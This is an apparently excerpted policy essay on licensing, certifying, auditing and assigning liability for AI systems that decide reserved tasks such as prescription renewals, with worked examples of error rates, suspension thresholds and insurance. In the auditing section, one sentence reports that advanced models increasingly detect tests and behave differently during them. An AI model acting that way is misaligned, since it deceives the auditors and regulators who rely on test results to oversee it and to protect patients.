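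Planted errors can keep reviewers alert and measure their performance. If a clinic adds wrong renewals equal to 2% of the caseload, the doctor who reviews 40 cases a day will encounter an error nearly every day instead of once a month. The clinic can then calculate her catch rate, and have other experts recheck the decisions she overturned to estimate f. The clinic must remove the planted errors before they reach a pharmacy. Planted errors test only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

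Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote can increase the share of errors missed if each reviewer misses most of them. For example, if three people each independently miss 60% of errors, a majority vote misses about 65%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* found this pattern in one experiment where 10% of the images contained the target. Most individual judgements of the images containing the target were wrong, so combining them raised the miss rate.

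Reviewers can add more when they have information the system lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that giving radiologists information about the patient's context improved their performance, but giving them AI predictions did not. For prescription renewals, that could mean giving the doctor the patient's full medical record.

The most promising change is to review fewer cases. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, has proposed that AI read the cases where it is confident and clinicians read the rest, with AI help shown only when they are unsure. Suppose again that a system errs in 1% of renewals, and that 80% of the errors fall in a risky tenth of cases, where its error rate is therefore 8%. The doctor still catches half of the errors she reviews and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions. If she reviews only the risky tenth,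 the overall error rate falls from 1% to about 0.8%. If she reviews everything, it rises to 2.5%.

Since the system can be confidently wrong, the clinic would also need a fixed list of cases that always go to the doctor. The system would decide all other cases on its own, so the design that makes the fewest errors may be illegal where the law requires a professional to decide each case personally.

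## Licensing, certifying and auditing a system for a reserved task

A regulator that wants to let an AI system decide cases on its own needs a legal way to grant and withdraw that permission. It could approve the software as a product, as the FDA approves defibrillators. It could license the system much as it would license a doctor. Or it could certify one version of the system for one task in one setting.

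| | Product approval | Practitioner licence | Task certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator examines | Performance in a stated use | General competence, then supervised practice | One version doing one task with local patients and records |
| Who decides | A product regulator, such as the FDA | A licensing board or a new federal office | A regulator or certifier that knows the task |
| What the approval covers | The stated use, wherever buyers adopt it | A range of functions at a set level of autonomy | That task in that setting |
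| How it ends | Recall or withdrawal | Expiry, suspension or revocation | Expiry, a change of version or setting, or results outside set limits |

### Approving the software as a product

The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, 2025). A manufacturer states what its product is for and submits evidence for that use. This process suited the eye-screening system IDx-DR because the FDA could judge it on two error rates in one group of patients.

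A general-purpose language model has no short list of uses and often no single manufacturer. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that one company may build a model, another adapt it and a third extend it with plug-ins, and that no clear rule determines which of them answers to the regulator. The FDA could still approve a narrow service built on such a model if conventional software enforced its limits.

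An autonomous prescribing system needs both FDA approval and permission under state law. FDA approval doesn't make a device a licensed practitioner, so a state that reserves prescribing for licensed people would still have to change or suspend its rule.

Manufacturers normally need the FDA's approval before they change a device in a way that could affect its safety. Since 2022, US law has let them get some changes approved in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", which describes each change and how the manufacturer will test it. Changes within the plan need no new application. This works well for an eye-screening company that expects to support a second camera, because it can specify beforehand which patients it will photograph and what error rates it must meet. It works less well for replacing one language model with another, since the new model may make errors that nobody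 planned to look for.

The European Union's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including keeping logs, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. In July 2026, *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) still gave August 2026 as the start date for the monitoring and reporting duties. *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026) gives the later dates of 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes assisting judges, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

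The Act's oversight duty requires that people be able to monitor a system and stop it, but it does not require anyone to approve each decision. The duty therefore does not rule out autonomous use, though national law still determines who may prescribe.

### Licensing software like a practitioner

Bressman and colleagues would license generative AI in roughly the way states license doctors and nurse practitioners. Penn LDI summarises the steps:

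1. The system passes national exams in the particular skills it will need.
2. It works under supervision in accredited hospitals, in a kind of residency.
3. It receives a licence that lists its functions, the patients it may serve and how much autonomy it has.
4. Each hospital decides which of those functions to allow, and can switch the system off if it misses local targets.
5. The system repeats updated tests every year, and a board reviews its clinical results.

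The board could put a system on probation, require a fix, or suspend or revoke its licence. It would also publish a database of disciplined models. Ideally, a new federal board would run the scheme, the FDA would keep its role in testing before release, and state medical boards would handle discipline.

The hospital's own decision is probably the most valuable step, because performance depends so much on local patients and records. Trang (2025) reports in *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?* that the developer would get a licence for the base model. This part of the scheme is less convincing, because the instructions a company adds, the drugs it lets the system prescribe and the records it connects can all change the system's decisions without any change to the base model.

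*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) proposes a similar scheme with a more specific pass mark. Emanuel and Wachter disagree about whether AI alone will outperform doctors who use it, but they can agree on a licence because it would test that question one task at a time.

Bergman explained the plan to Penn LDI using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. A system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for a defined scope of work in that clinic and would have to renew the licence every year or two.

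In Bergman's example, the licensed system takes histories and recommends next steps but may not prescribe without a clinician, so the first licence would leave the reserved task with a human. The plan could still lead to autonomous prescribing later. Bergman argues that only systems working with little or no supervision can make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors.

Under Bergman's proposal, Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, to run the scheme. The office's certificates would bind the states, but the states would still control scope of practice and supervision. A state might therefore have to accept that a system is competent to prescribe, but could still forbid it from prescribing. This division is sensible because competence is only one reason to require a professional to perform a task personally.

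### Why passing a medical exam is weak evidence about a machine

An exam for human doctors can leave out many of the skills they need, because people who have the knowledge it tests usually have those skills too. Someone who knows which drugs damage the kidneys has nearly always spent years around patients and learned to notice when one is confused or has misread a label. A language model can have the knowledge without those skills, so the same score is weaker evidence that it can do a doctor's work.

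Exam questions supply the relevant facts, while a system in a clinic has to find them. Language models could pass practice versions of the US medical licensing exam by 2023, but the best model tested on the patient records in *PhysicianBench* in 2026 completed fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks.

The score is also an average, so it can hide a gap in one subject. On an exam with 280 questions, a model could get all ten questions about kidney disease wrong and still score 96%. A human with such a gap would be unusual, and would treat far fewer patients than the model. The model may also have seen some of the questions during training, in which case its score partly measures memory.

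Using the median as the pass mark makes the exam harder for a system than for humans, who only have to pass, but this doesn't help much because the exam is the wrong test. Even a score of 99% would not show how often a system renews metformin for someone whose kidneys are failing. The examiners would also have to release a median for the first step of the USMLE, which has reported only pass or fail since 2022.

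Supporters can fairly reply that the exam is only a first filter. It is cheap to run, and a system that fails it probably shouldn't treat patients. Nearly all the useful evidence must then come from supervised practice, so the number of patients seen under supervision matters more than the exam score.

### The Cicero Institute's model bill

The most permissive proposal comes from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Its model bill would let states license companies to treat patients through AI, including "fully autonomous" systems that diagnose and prescribe without a human considering each case. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). ALEC, which drafts model laws for state legislators, has posted a nearly identical draft, the *Clinical AI Services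 Act*.

Under Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (August 2026), a company starts with a provisional licence, normally for at least two years. It gets a full licence if the state's licensing director finds that its performance meets or exceeds human benchmarks. An earlier version, *The AI Medical Services Act*, defines the human standard as a "reasonably prudent" provider in the same or a similar specialty. Neither version allows the AI to prescribe controlled substances.

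The director has 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if it needs a full ethics review. If the director misses the deadline, the company gets a provisional licence automatically once it swears that it meets the minimum requirements. That licence lasts 90 days or until the director decides, whichever comes first, so a system could treat patients before the government has finished checking it.

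The supermajority rule is a bigger problem. The director needs approval from two-thirds of an advisory board to adopt any general rule or benchmark that materially restricts what licensed systems may do. The board has nine members, so four can block a restriction that the other five want. The governor appoints all nine and can remove any of them at any time. The director must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy.

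Cicero's rule puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because it makes a general limit on a system harder to justify when less is known about the system. A system that handles 250 cases without a serious error could still have a true error rate of 1%. That possibility is a good reason to limit its use until more results come in, but it isn't evidence that the system is dangerous.

Cicero defends the rule as a safeguard against professions that restrict competitors to protect their incomes. The worry is reasonable, since there is evidence that professional associations helped spread licensing. A state could address this worry by requiring the director to publish the safety evidence for every rule, whether it tightens or loosens the limits, and by deciding the vote by simple majority.

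During the provisional period, the bill lets the director cap a company's number of patients, confine its service to certain areas or diseases, and require doctors to confirm a set number of decisions. But the patient caps and geographic limits do not apply to consenting patients who have a doctor's referral or attestation and meet one of several "high-need" criteria, such as having multiple chronic conditions. These patients are often the hardest to prescribe for safely, so a cap meant to limit early harm might not cover the people most at risk.

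The bill also treats a company that uses its own software on patients as practising medicine, which states regulate, rather than selling a device, which the FDA regulates. One of its licence classes covers services that do not rely on FDA clearance. A state can write that distinction into its law, but it can't make the FDA or a federal court accept it.

### The Healthy Technology Act

The Healthy Technology Act, a federal bill, would count an AI system as a practitioner who can prescribe a drug if a state statute authorises it to prescribe that drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the system (AGORA, *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, 2025). Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee (ABC News, *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs*, 2025).

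The bill would settle whether federal law requires a human prescriber, which is an open question for Utah's trials. It might not help Utah's current systems, though, because Utah's contracts suspend the enforcement of state rules, and a court might not regard that as a statute authorising an AI system to prescribe a particular drug. Nobody has had to show the FDA how well any of these systems performs, either.

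The bill sets no reliability standard and leaves that to the FDA and the states. Read literally, it doesn't require the FDA to have approved the system for prescribing, so a state could authorise a system that the FDA had cleared for some other purpose. Congress could close this gap by requiring the FDA's decision to cover the same drugs and the same kind of use as the state's.

### Objections from doctors, nurses and medical boards

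In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, the editorial published with Bressman and colleagues' proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) welcome the proposal as a "clever thought experiment". They accept that licensing could be more flexible than current rules for systems that do many things and keep changing. But they doubt whether medical boards could acquire the necessary expertise, expect that some central regulation would still be needed, and call responsibility for errors a "thorny question".

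The proposal addresses the second point by keeping the FDA's testing before release. A federal board with its own engineers could partly address the first, but state boards would still handle discipline, and their investigators, who are used to questioning doctors, would need quite different skills to find out why a model made an error.

The editorial also suggests that a language model's mistakes resemble human ones, such as lapses of judgement. That may be true of a single mistake, but suspending a careless doctor removes one source of errors from one practice, while suspending a model could close a service that thousands of patients use. Boards would therefore be under pressure not to suspend a model.

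The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes licensing AI as a physician (*Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*). In June 2026 its delegates voted to press for laws requiring AI to work at the direction of the treating physician, according to a news report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). They also asked the AMA to study licensing for autonomous systems. In the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), one doctor had proposed going further, with model laws to stop the national federation of medical boards from enabling independent licences for AI.

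By October the AMA had published a framework for AI that takes on clinical functions. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports its principle that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. Nonalgorithmic notes that the framework uses the word "licensure", which it defines as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity". The AMA's objection to a licence for AI is therefore partly about what the licence would mean, since its own framework would authorise a function, while Cicero would create a new kind of provider.

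*Healthcare workers warn*, from the AFT, a union that represents teachers and health workers, quotes nurses and junior doctors who object to Cicero's bill. They fear that hospitals would use AI to avoid hiring staff, that clinicians would lose their skills, and that companies could use the bill's anti-protectionism language to attack safe-staffing rules. Michael Massey, a trainee family doctor, describes realising during a visit that a patient had missed several appointments and had worse dementia than anyone had recognised. He arranged a quick follow-up and extra support.

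Software could flag missed appointments, perhaps more reliably than a busy doctor, but if it received only typed answers, it would be much less likely than the doctor to notice the patient's condition. A trial should therefore include patients like Massey's and compare the system with the care they would otherwise get, which in some rural areas means a long wait. The staffing objection, by contrast, would grow stronger as the system improved, because a more reliable system makes closing a clinic more tempting. A legislature would have to address that directly.

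Massey's further claim that there would be no accountability goes too far, because Cicero's earlier version requires malpractice insurance, a bond and a named medical director, and lets the state revoke a licence. But that version also says that being medical director does not by itself make the doctor liable for what the system does, so patients would have a company to blame but no individual who had considered their case.

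Utah's medical board raises the most practical objection, which is that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. Only a test of the task itself, not a practitioner licence, could settle whether that is true.

### Certifying one task in one setting

Eide and Holt base certification on the task rather than the system. Their example is a hospital robot that can deliver meals and help patients move from a bed to a wheelchair. The robot needs a separate certificate for each job because an error in moving a patient can break a hip, while a failed delivery is an inconvenience.

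For each task, the certifier lists the required skills and sets a minimum score for each. The system must meet every critical minimum, however well it scores on other skills. In the wheelchair example, the robot must detect that a patient is tipping more than eight degrees off course and start to support them within 150 milliseconds. Excellent navigation wouldn't make up for failing that test. A prescribing certificate could similarly require separate passes for reading the label, finding interactions and recognising when to involve a doctor.

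Eide and Holt's method also depends on whether experts can score a skill consistently. For skills that affect safety, they want the lower confidence limit on a standard agreement score to be at least 0.80. If experts can't agree that closely, the skill is left off the certificate and the operator must control the risk another way, such as through human oversight. The psychiatrists who disagreed about AI replies on mental health would almost certainly fail this test. Under this approach, a counselling system could not earn full autonomy just from a good average score given by people who disagree about what a good reply is.

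Eide and Holt's scheme is still only a design, and they have not certified a robot. Some of their proposed tests are also very small. They would accept a minimum of 15 simulated stumbles for fall detection, and acknowledge that a robot that caught all 15 could still miss almost a fifth of stumbles. The scheme's structure is worth copying, but a regulator would need far larger samples.

Utah's contracts are the closest existing equivalent to a task certificate, because each covers a named service with a fixed list of treatments. In November 2026 the state published a draft law that would require such contracts for any clinical AI that acts before a professional reviews the case, as Nonalgorithmic reports in *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The contracts are temporary, and the companies would face regular audits.

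The draft also defines "meaningful review" in a way that would stop companies from calling an autonomous system assistive. A licensed professional must evaluate each output for the individual patient before it takes effect, and must be able to change it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or reviewing with too little time or information doesn't count. By that definition, most cases in the later phases of the Doctronic trial get no meaningful review before the patient receives the drug.

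Hospitals would have to record which version of each tool is running, which patients it serves, who may act on its output and who must be told when it fails. A local certificate should contain roughly the same information. But hospitals may find the technical information harder to get, because from 28 December 2026 a federal rule will stop requiring certified health record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs.

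The main drawback of local certification is cost. If 500 clinics each had to test 3,000 renewals, experts would have to grade 1.5 million decisions. It would be cheaper if one public body ran the large trial and each clinic ran a smaller check for unexpected errors caused by its own records, equipment and patients. Bergman also regards local checks as essential, and cites a sepsis-warning system to show that a vendor's good results may not hold for a hospital's own patients.

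Each task would also need its own pass mark. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm, and said that nobody knows (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). Even so, more than 280 bills on AI in health care reached state legislatures in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law by the end of July.

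### What auditors need after approval

A regulator's approval is based on past results, whichever route it chooses. Auditors need a log of every case to check whether those results still hold. The log should record what information the system received, which version was used, what it decided and whether the system involved a doctor.

Cicero's August version requires a company to keep a copy of every version of its system, including its instructions, for two years so that the state can replay a decision. But it exempts parts the company can't access, such as general-purpose language models from other firms. In many services, that would exempt the part that makes the decision. The earlier version had no such exemption. A state could instead require the company to use a model whose supplier agrees to preserve it.

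Companies also need to report incidents. Cicero's earlier version covers near misses and serious malfunctions as well as deaths and injuries. Including near misses is useful because they are more common and reveal faults sooner. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures like the one aviation has. They also explain that voluntary reporting is unlikely to work because a company that documents its system's weaknesses helps its competitors and anyone who wants to sue it.

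Even an honest company can report only what it knows, but a regulator could find more by comparing the list of renewals with hospital admissions. Independent graders should also check a random sample of ordinary cases against full medical records. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly detect tests and behave differently during them, which is another reason to use live cases.

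### When to suspend a system

A regulator should decide in advance which results will suspend a system, because the operator can explain away a bad week afterwards. Suppose graders check 100 randomly chosen renewals a week from a system whose error rate is supposed to be at most 1%, and the regulator suspends it after any week with at least five errors. A system with an error rate of exactly 1% has about a 16% chance of being suspended needlessly over a year. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the system has an 81% chance of being suspended within two weeks.

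Suspending the system at four errors would catch the fault sooner, but the chance of a needless suspension would rise to 62% a year. The regulator could reduce this risk by responding in stages. It might reinstate human review for a week after four errors and suspend the system after five.

Errors that could kill a patient need a different rule. If the system renews even one drug it is forbidden to prescribe, it should be stopped at once, because conventional software was supposed to make that impossible. A single dangerous drug interaction might be enough to pause renewals of the drugs involved until someone finds out whether other patients are affected.

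Annual reports, which Cicero's earlier version requires, are too infrequent to catch a decline in a system's performance early. If a service renews 10,000 prescriptions a week and an update adds one error per 100 renewals, the service will make 5,200 extra errors in a year. The earlier version lets the state suspend a licence if performance declines, but somebody has to notice the decline first.

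Suspension also requires someone to take over the cases. Vara can send mammograms back to radiologists because its customers still employ them. A clinic that had dismissed its doctors would have to choose between using a faulty system and renewing no prescriptions. Cicero's earlier version requires a plan for moving patients' data within 72 hours if a company closes or loses its licence, but patients who have run out of tablets also need a prescriber. Regulators could require operators to keep enough doctors on call, though this would reduce the savings.

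### Updates and the choice of auditor

Every approval should list the model, the instructions it receives, the drug database and the other software it uses, because a change to any of them can change the system's decisions. Correcting a spelling mistake on a payment page shouldn't require a new trial, but replacing the model should, even if its supplier describes the replacement as an improvement. For changes in between, the regulator could agree on tests with the developer in advance, as the FDA does, and have an outside body run them on cases the developer has never seen.

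An operator that chooses its own auditor can replace one who finds too many errors. A regulator can prevent this by charging every operator a fee and assigning the auditors itself. It should also publish the audit results, so that a clinic can see whether a system has failed elsewhere.

Two American initiatives from 2026 involve outside checks on AI, but neither would be enough to authorise a reserved task. One is Connecticut's pilot of independent verification organisations, and the other is an agreement with the White House under which leading AI companies will hire outside auditors. An auditor can find that a developer has sound safety controls without measuring how often a clinic's system renews a prescription it should refuse. A verification organisation could measure that by testing the clinic's whole service on real cases, but its certificate would not by itself change the law on who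 may prescribe.

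## Who pays when an authorised system errs

Requiring a professional to perform a task personally helps an injured patient because it establishes in advance who is responsible for the decision. That person owes the patient a duty of care, usually carries malpractice insurance and can lose their licence. If an AI system decides and no professional considers the case, the patient may have several companies to sue but no clear claim against any of them.

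Suppose Ruth takes metformin for diabetes. In March, a hospital blood test shows her kidneys are failing, but the hospital forgets to tell her. In May, an authorised AI system asks whether her health has changed. She honestly answers no, and the system renews the drug for 90 days without seeing the test. Acid builds up in her blood, she spends a week in intensive care, and her losses come to $60,000. Overall, the system makes serious errors no more often than its regulator allows.

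If a doctor had renewed the drug, Ruth would at least know whom to sue. She might still lose, because she would have to show that a reasonably careful doctor would have looked for the test, and busy doctors often don't. But a licensing board could investigate the doctor even if her suit failed. With an AI system, the company that runs it could blame the supplier of the language model, the supplier could blame the company's design, and both could blame the hospital.

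### One wrong renewal under five rules

| Rule | What Ruth must prove | Who pays | What the rule encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody fell short of the professional standard, and this injured her | The operator, if it fell short | As much care as the profession usually takes |
| Product liability | A defect in the system injured her | The developer, and perhaps the model's supplier | Safer design and updates |
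| Strict liability of the operator | The renewal was unsafe for her and injured her | The operator, however careful it was | Preventing errors, but also refusing risky patients |
| Liability of the signing professional | The named doctor owed her care and failed to provide it | The doctor or the doctor's insurer | Checking each case, or charging for the risk |
| Compensation fund | The renewal was wrong and injured her | All operators, through a levy | Very little, unless the levy depends on each operator's record |

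In a negligence case, Ruth's chances depend largely on whether the court judges the decision itself or how the company built the system. If the court asks whether a careful doctor would have renewed the drug, Ruth has about the same chance as she would against a doctor. If it asks whether the company designed and tested the system carefully, the company can point to its trial results, and Ruth may lose even if the same decision by a doctor would have been malpractice. Judging the decision seems fairer, since patients would otherwise lose a claim just because the state let a machine take the doctor's place.

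Either way, a negligence rule gives the company little reason to be safer than the profession. Suppose that connecting the system to hospital records would cost $1 million a year and prevent 30 injuries like Ruth's, which together cause $1.8 million in losses. If careful doctors don't normally check those records, the company can save money by ignoring them without being negligent. It would connect the system if it had to pay for every wrong renewal.

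Under strict liability, payouts would use up Doctronic's whole reported fee of $4 if one renewal in 15,000 caused an injury like Ruth's. The operator might respond by making the system safer, but it might also turn away anyone with a complicated medical history. The operator would pay nothing if the system needlessly refused to renew a man's blood-pressure tablets and he had a stroke as a result. A state that adopts strict liability should therefore also measure wrongful refusals.

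Making the signing doctor liable works only if the doctor reviews each case, because a doctor who only signs can do little about errors except charge for the risk.

With a compensation fund, Ruth wouldn't need to sue anyone. A levy of 50 cents on each of a million renewals would pay for eight injuries like hers. But careless operators would pay the same flat levy as careful ones, so the fund would need to charge operators according to their records or recover money from those at fault.

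Strict liability for the operator is probably the best arrangement for systems that decide alone, with a fund for cases where the operator can't pay. The operator chooses the model, the safeguards and the patients, and an injured patient would not have to understand those choices to win a claim.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, expressly including software, whether or not they were careless. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a start date that an official correction in May made one day earlier. An AI system already on the market will probably come under the new rules once its developer substantially modifies it, since the EU treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

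If Ruth lived in the EU, she would have to prove that the system was defective and that the defect injured her. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The company would probably argue that nobody can expect perfection from a system whose regulator accepted some errors. That argument has some force, but complying with the law protects a manufacturer only if a legal requirement caused the defect. No regulator required the system to renew metformin without a kidney test. Ruth would do better to challenge that part of the design than to argue that one wrong decision proves a defect.

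Several rules make a defect easier to prove. Once Ruth shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the log of her renewal. The court must presume a defect if:

- the company does not disclose the evidence;
- the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- the injury came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

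If Ruth establishes a defect, and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The recitals in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which explain the law's aims, give machine learning as an example of such complexity and state that a claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

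The hospital's own mistake doesn't reduce what the company must pay Ruth, although a court could reduce her compensation if she had lied about her health. The company also can't limit its liability to her by contract. The supplier of the language model may also be liable if the model was a defective component, but not if the fault was in how the company designed the service around it.

A developer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence. A developer that missed a discoverable defect because it ran too few tests shouldn't benefit from the defence.

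The directive does much less for people harmed by AI in law or auditing. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or private data, but not purely financial loss. A man who lost a lawsuit because an AI system missed a deadline could not claim under it, and neither could investors misled by an AI audit. The directive also excludes services as such and mere information. A system that sends a prescription to a pharmacy is fairly clearly a product, but a court might treat a chatbot's medical advice as information. *AI and Digital Health Products*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, interprets the directive broadly, as covering harm from AI-enabled health products and services.

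The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. However, the Act imposes duties on companies without giving injured people a right to compensation.

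### California's AB 316 and the American courts

California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts says the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and describes the ban as narrow. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or show that somebody else was at fault. In Ruth's case, the company could not use the AI's autonomy as a defence, but unlike a company in the EU, it could try to reduce its liability by blaming the hospital.

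In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), published by her office, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell calls AB 316, the law she wrote, a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law is simple, but its power is limited. It stops companies from using the philosophers' responsibility gap as a legal defence, but it creates no new claim, so Ruth would still have to prove a defect or negligence. Under California's general negligence rule, as summarised by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care or skill.

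American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. The leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming attached to an app's AI characters. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions" within it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, which left the broader legal questions open, according to McGuireWoods.

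By that reasoning, Ruth should focus on the design decision to renew metformin without test results. If she instead complained that the chatbot had told her the drug was safe, the company could reply that she was objecting to something expressed in the app.

The question has come up again in California cases in which users and their families allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and suicide. According to the National Law Review, such suits combine strict product liability with negligence and failure to warn. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, a description that the National Law Review says would probably be decisive if a court accepted it. In another suit, described in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man claims that ChatGPT's medical advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

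None of these cases involves a system with permission to perform a reserved task. Such permission might help a patient like Ruth, because a company that prescribes would struggle to claim that it only provides information. Mello, the health law professor, told Marketplace that courts had not settled Doctronic's responsibility, mostly because nobody had yet asked them to.

### Liability in Utah's contracts and the licence proposals

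Utah's contract with Doctronic leaves patients' legal remedies intact. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made the company responsible for operating and monitoring the system, and for protecting the state agencies involved from any resulting claims. The contract requires the company to have adequate "financial resources" but sets no minimum for insurance. It also does not stop the company from using its terms of service to ask patients to waive some of their rights.

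The later contract with Nolla, the acne service, closes that gap. In it, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy forbids user terms that disclaim or limit liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs, and it reviews the terms before the service opens. But the clause preserving patients' remedies is narrower than Doctronic's. It mentions only people who are "physically harmed" and makes an exception for matters related to the relief the state granted. A future contract should combine Doctronic's remedies clause with Nolla's ban on disclaimers.

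Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, according to Fortune (2026). Company officials told Medical Economics (2026) that the policy is intended to hold the system to a standard comparable to a human clinician's. This suggests the insurer would pay if a doctor would have been liable for the same decision, which would help Ruth. But these are the company's own descriptions, and they leave open how much the insurer would pay, whether the policy covers faults in another firm's model, and what happens if one fault injures hundreds of people.

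Under Bressman and colleagues' plan for licensing AI systems, as Penn LDI summarises it, the supervising clinician and hospital are liable while a system has a restricted licence or performs riskier functions. Developers become liable when the system has more autonomy. This arrangement mostly matches liability to control, but it gives hospitals a reason to press for autonomy before the system is ready, because they would then stop paying for its errors.

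The Cicero Institute's earlier model bill gives the company itself a professional duty to patients, judged by what a reasonable human provider would do. The company must carry malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, for example $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. It must also keep cover for claims made after it closes and post a bond of at least $50,000.

Those amounts suit a doctor with a few thousand patients much better than a system with millions. If 1% of the 25,500 errors in the earlier faulty-update example caused injuries like Ruth's, the losses would be $15.3 million, and $3 million of insurance would cover about a fifth. The minimum bond wouldn't cover even Ruth's losses. Required insurance should rise with the number of patients a single fault could affect.

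The bill also caps compensation for pain and suffering while a company has a provisional licence, except in cases such as gross negligence. The cap is meant to attract companies, but it applies when there is the least evidence about a system, so the first patients would take the greatest risk and have the weakest claim to compensation.

### Whether insurance could replace certification

Some people would let insurers decide which systems are safe enough. An insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, so it has a reason to test a system carefully, and a dangerous system would be too expensive to insure.

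Insurance premiums can push operators toward safer systems when errors are common and easy to trace. Suppose that two systems each renew a million prescriptions a year. One injures 100 patients and the other 20, and each injury leads to a $60,000 claim. The expected claims are $6 million and $1.2 million, so the premiums should differ by about $4.80 per renewal. That is more than Doctronic's reported fee, so the operator of the worse system would have to improve it or shut it down.

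The difference falls to 24 cents if the errors are hidden and only one injured patient in 20 connects the injury to the renewal and claims. A regulator should care about all the injuries, not just the claims that matter to an insurer.

Rare errors are hard for insurers to price, because even after 3,000 error-free renewals, the rate of serious errors could be as high as one in 1,000. If one serious error in 50 caused an injury like Ruth's, the expected cost could be anything up to $1.20 per renewal. The insurer would have to guess or pay for a larger test like the one a certifier would run.

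Errors that injure many patients at once are the hardest to insure. An insurer that covers 1,000 doctors, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year, expects about ten claims and will rarely see more than 20. A system with a 1% chance of injuring 1,000 patients at once has the same average cost, $10 million a year, but in a bad year the insurer would need $1 billion. The insurer will therefore cap its payout. If the cap is $3 million, its expected payout is only $30,000 a year, so the premium would reflect 0.3% of the expected harm.

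Policies may also leave it unclear whether a repeated error counts as one claim. The lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan warn that insurers could treat losses from an AI tool as one claim with a single limit, or as many separate claims. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 million per claim after the company has paid the first $100,000. If the 255 people injured by the faulty update each claim $60,000 separately, the insurer pays nothing. If their claims count as one, it pays at most $1 million of the $15.3 million total.

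Selling different kinds of policy may not reduce an insurer's risk from AI errors. If products in several industries relied on the same model, one fault could lead to claims under several kinds of policy. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) lists possible AI losses across many kinds of insurance, including injuries from self-driving cars and illness from contaminated drinking water.

Insurers have become more cautious about AI. Covington's *AI brings new insurance concerns for healthcare providers* (December 2023) reported that malpractice policies had not yet changed to address AI, and that insurers often respond to new risks by excluding them or offering only limited cover. Dental Protection, part of a British mutual whose benefits are discretionary, now limits when it will protect members who use AI or robots. A dentist who supervises an AI system therefore can't assume that existing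 cover applies.

By February 2026, traditional insurers were worried about "silently covering" AI risks they did not understand, the head of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI liability cover, told S&P Global Market Intelligence. Testudo benefits from that worry, but the concern is consistent with the arithmetic.

The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* describes a new insurance product from the start-up Armilla that pays legal costs and compensation if a chatbot performs well below expectations. This is a sensible way to insure against a decline in performance, and it gives the insurer a reason to measure it. But the policy might not cover injuries like Ruth's, which came from one of the errors that everyone expected the system to make.

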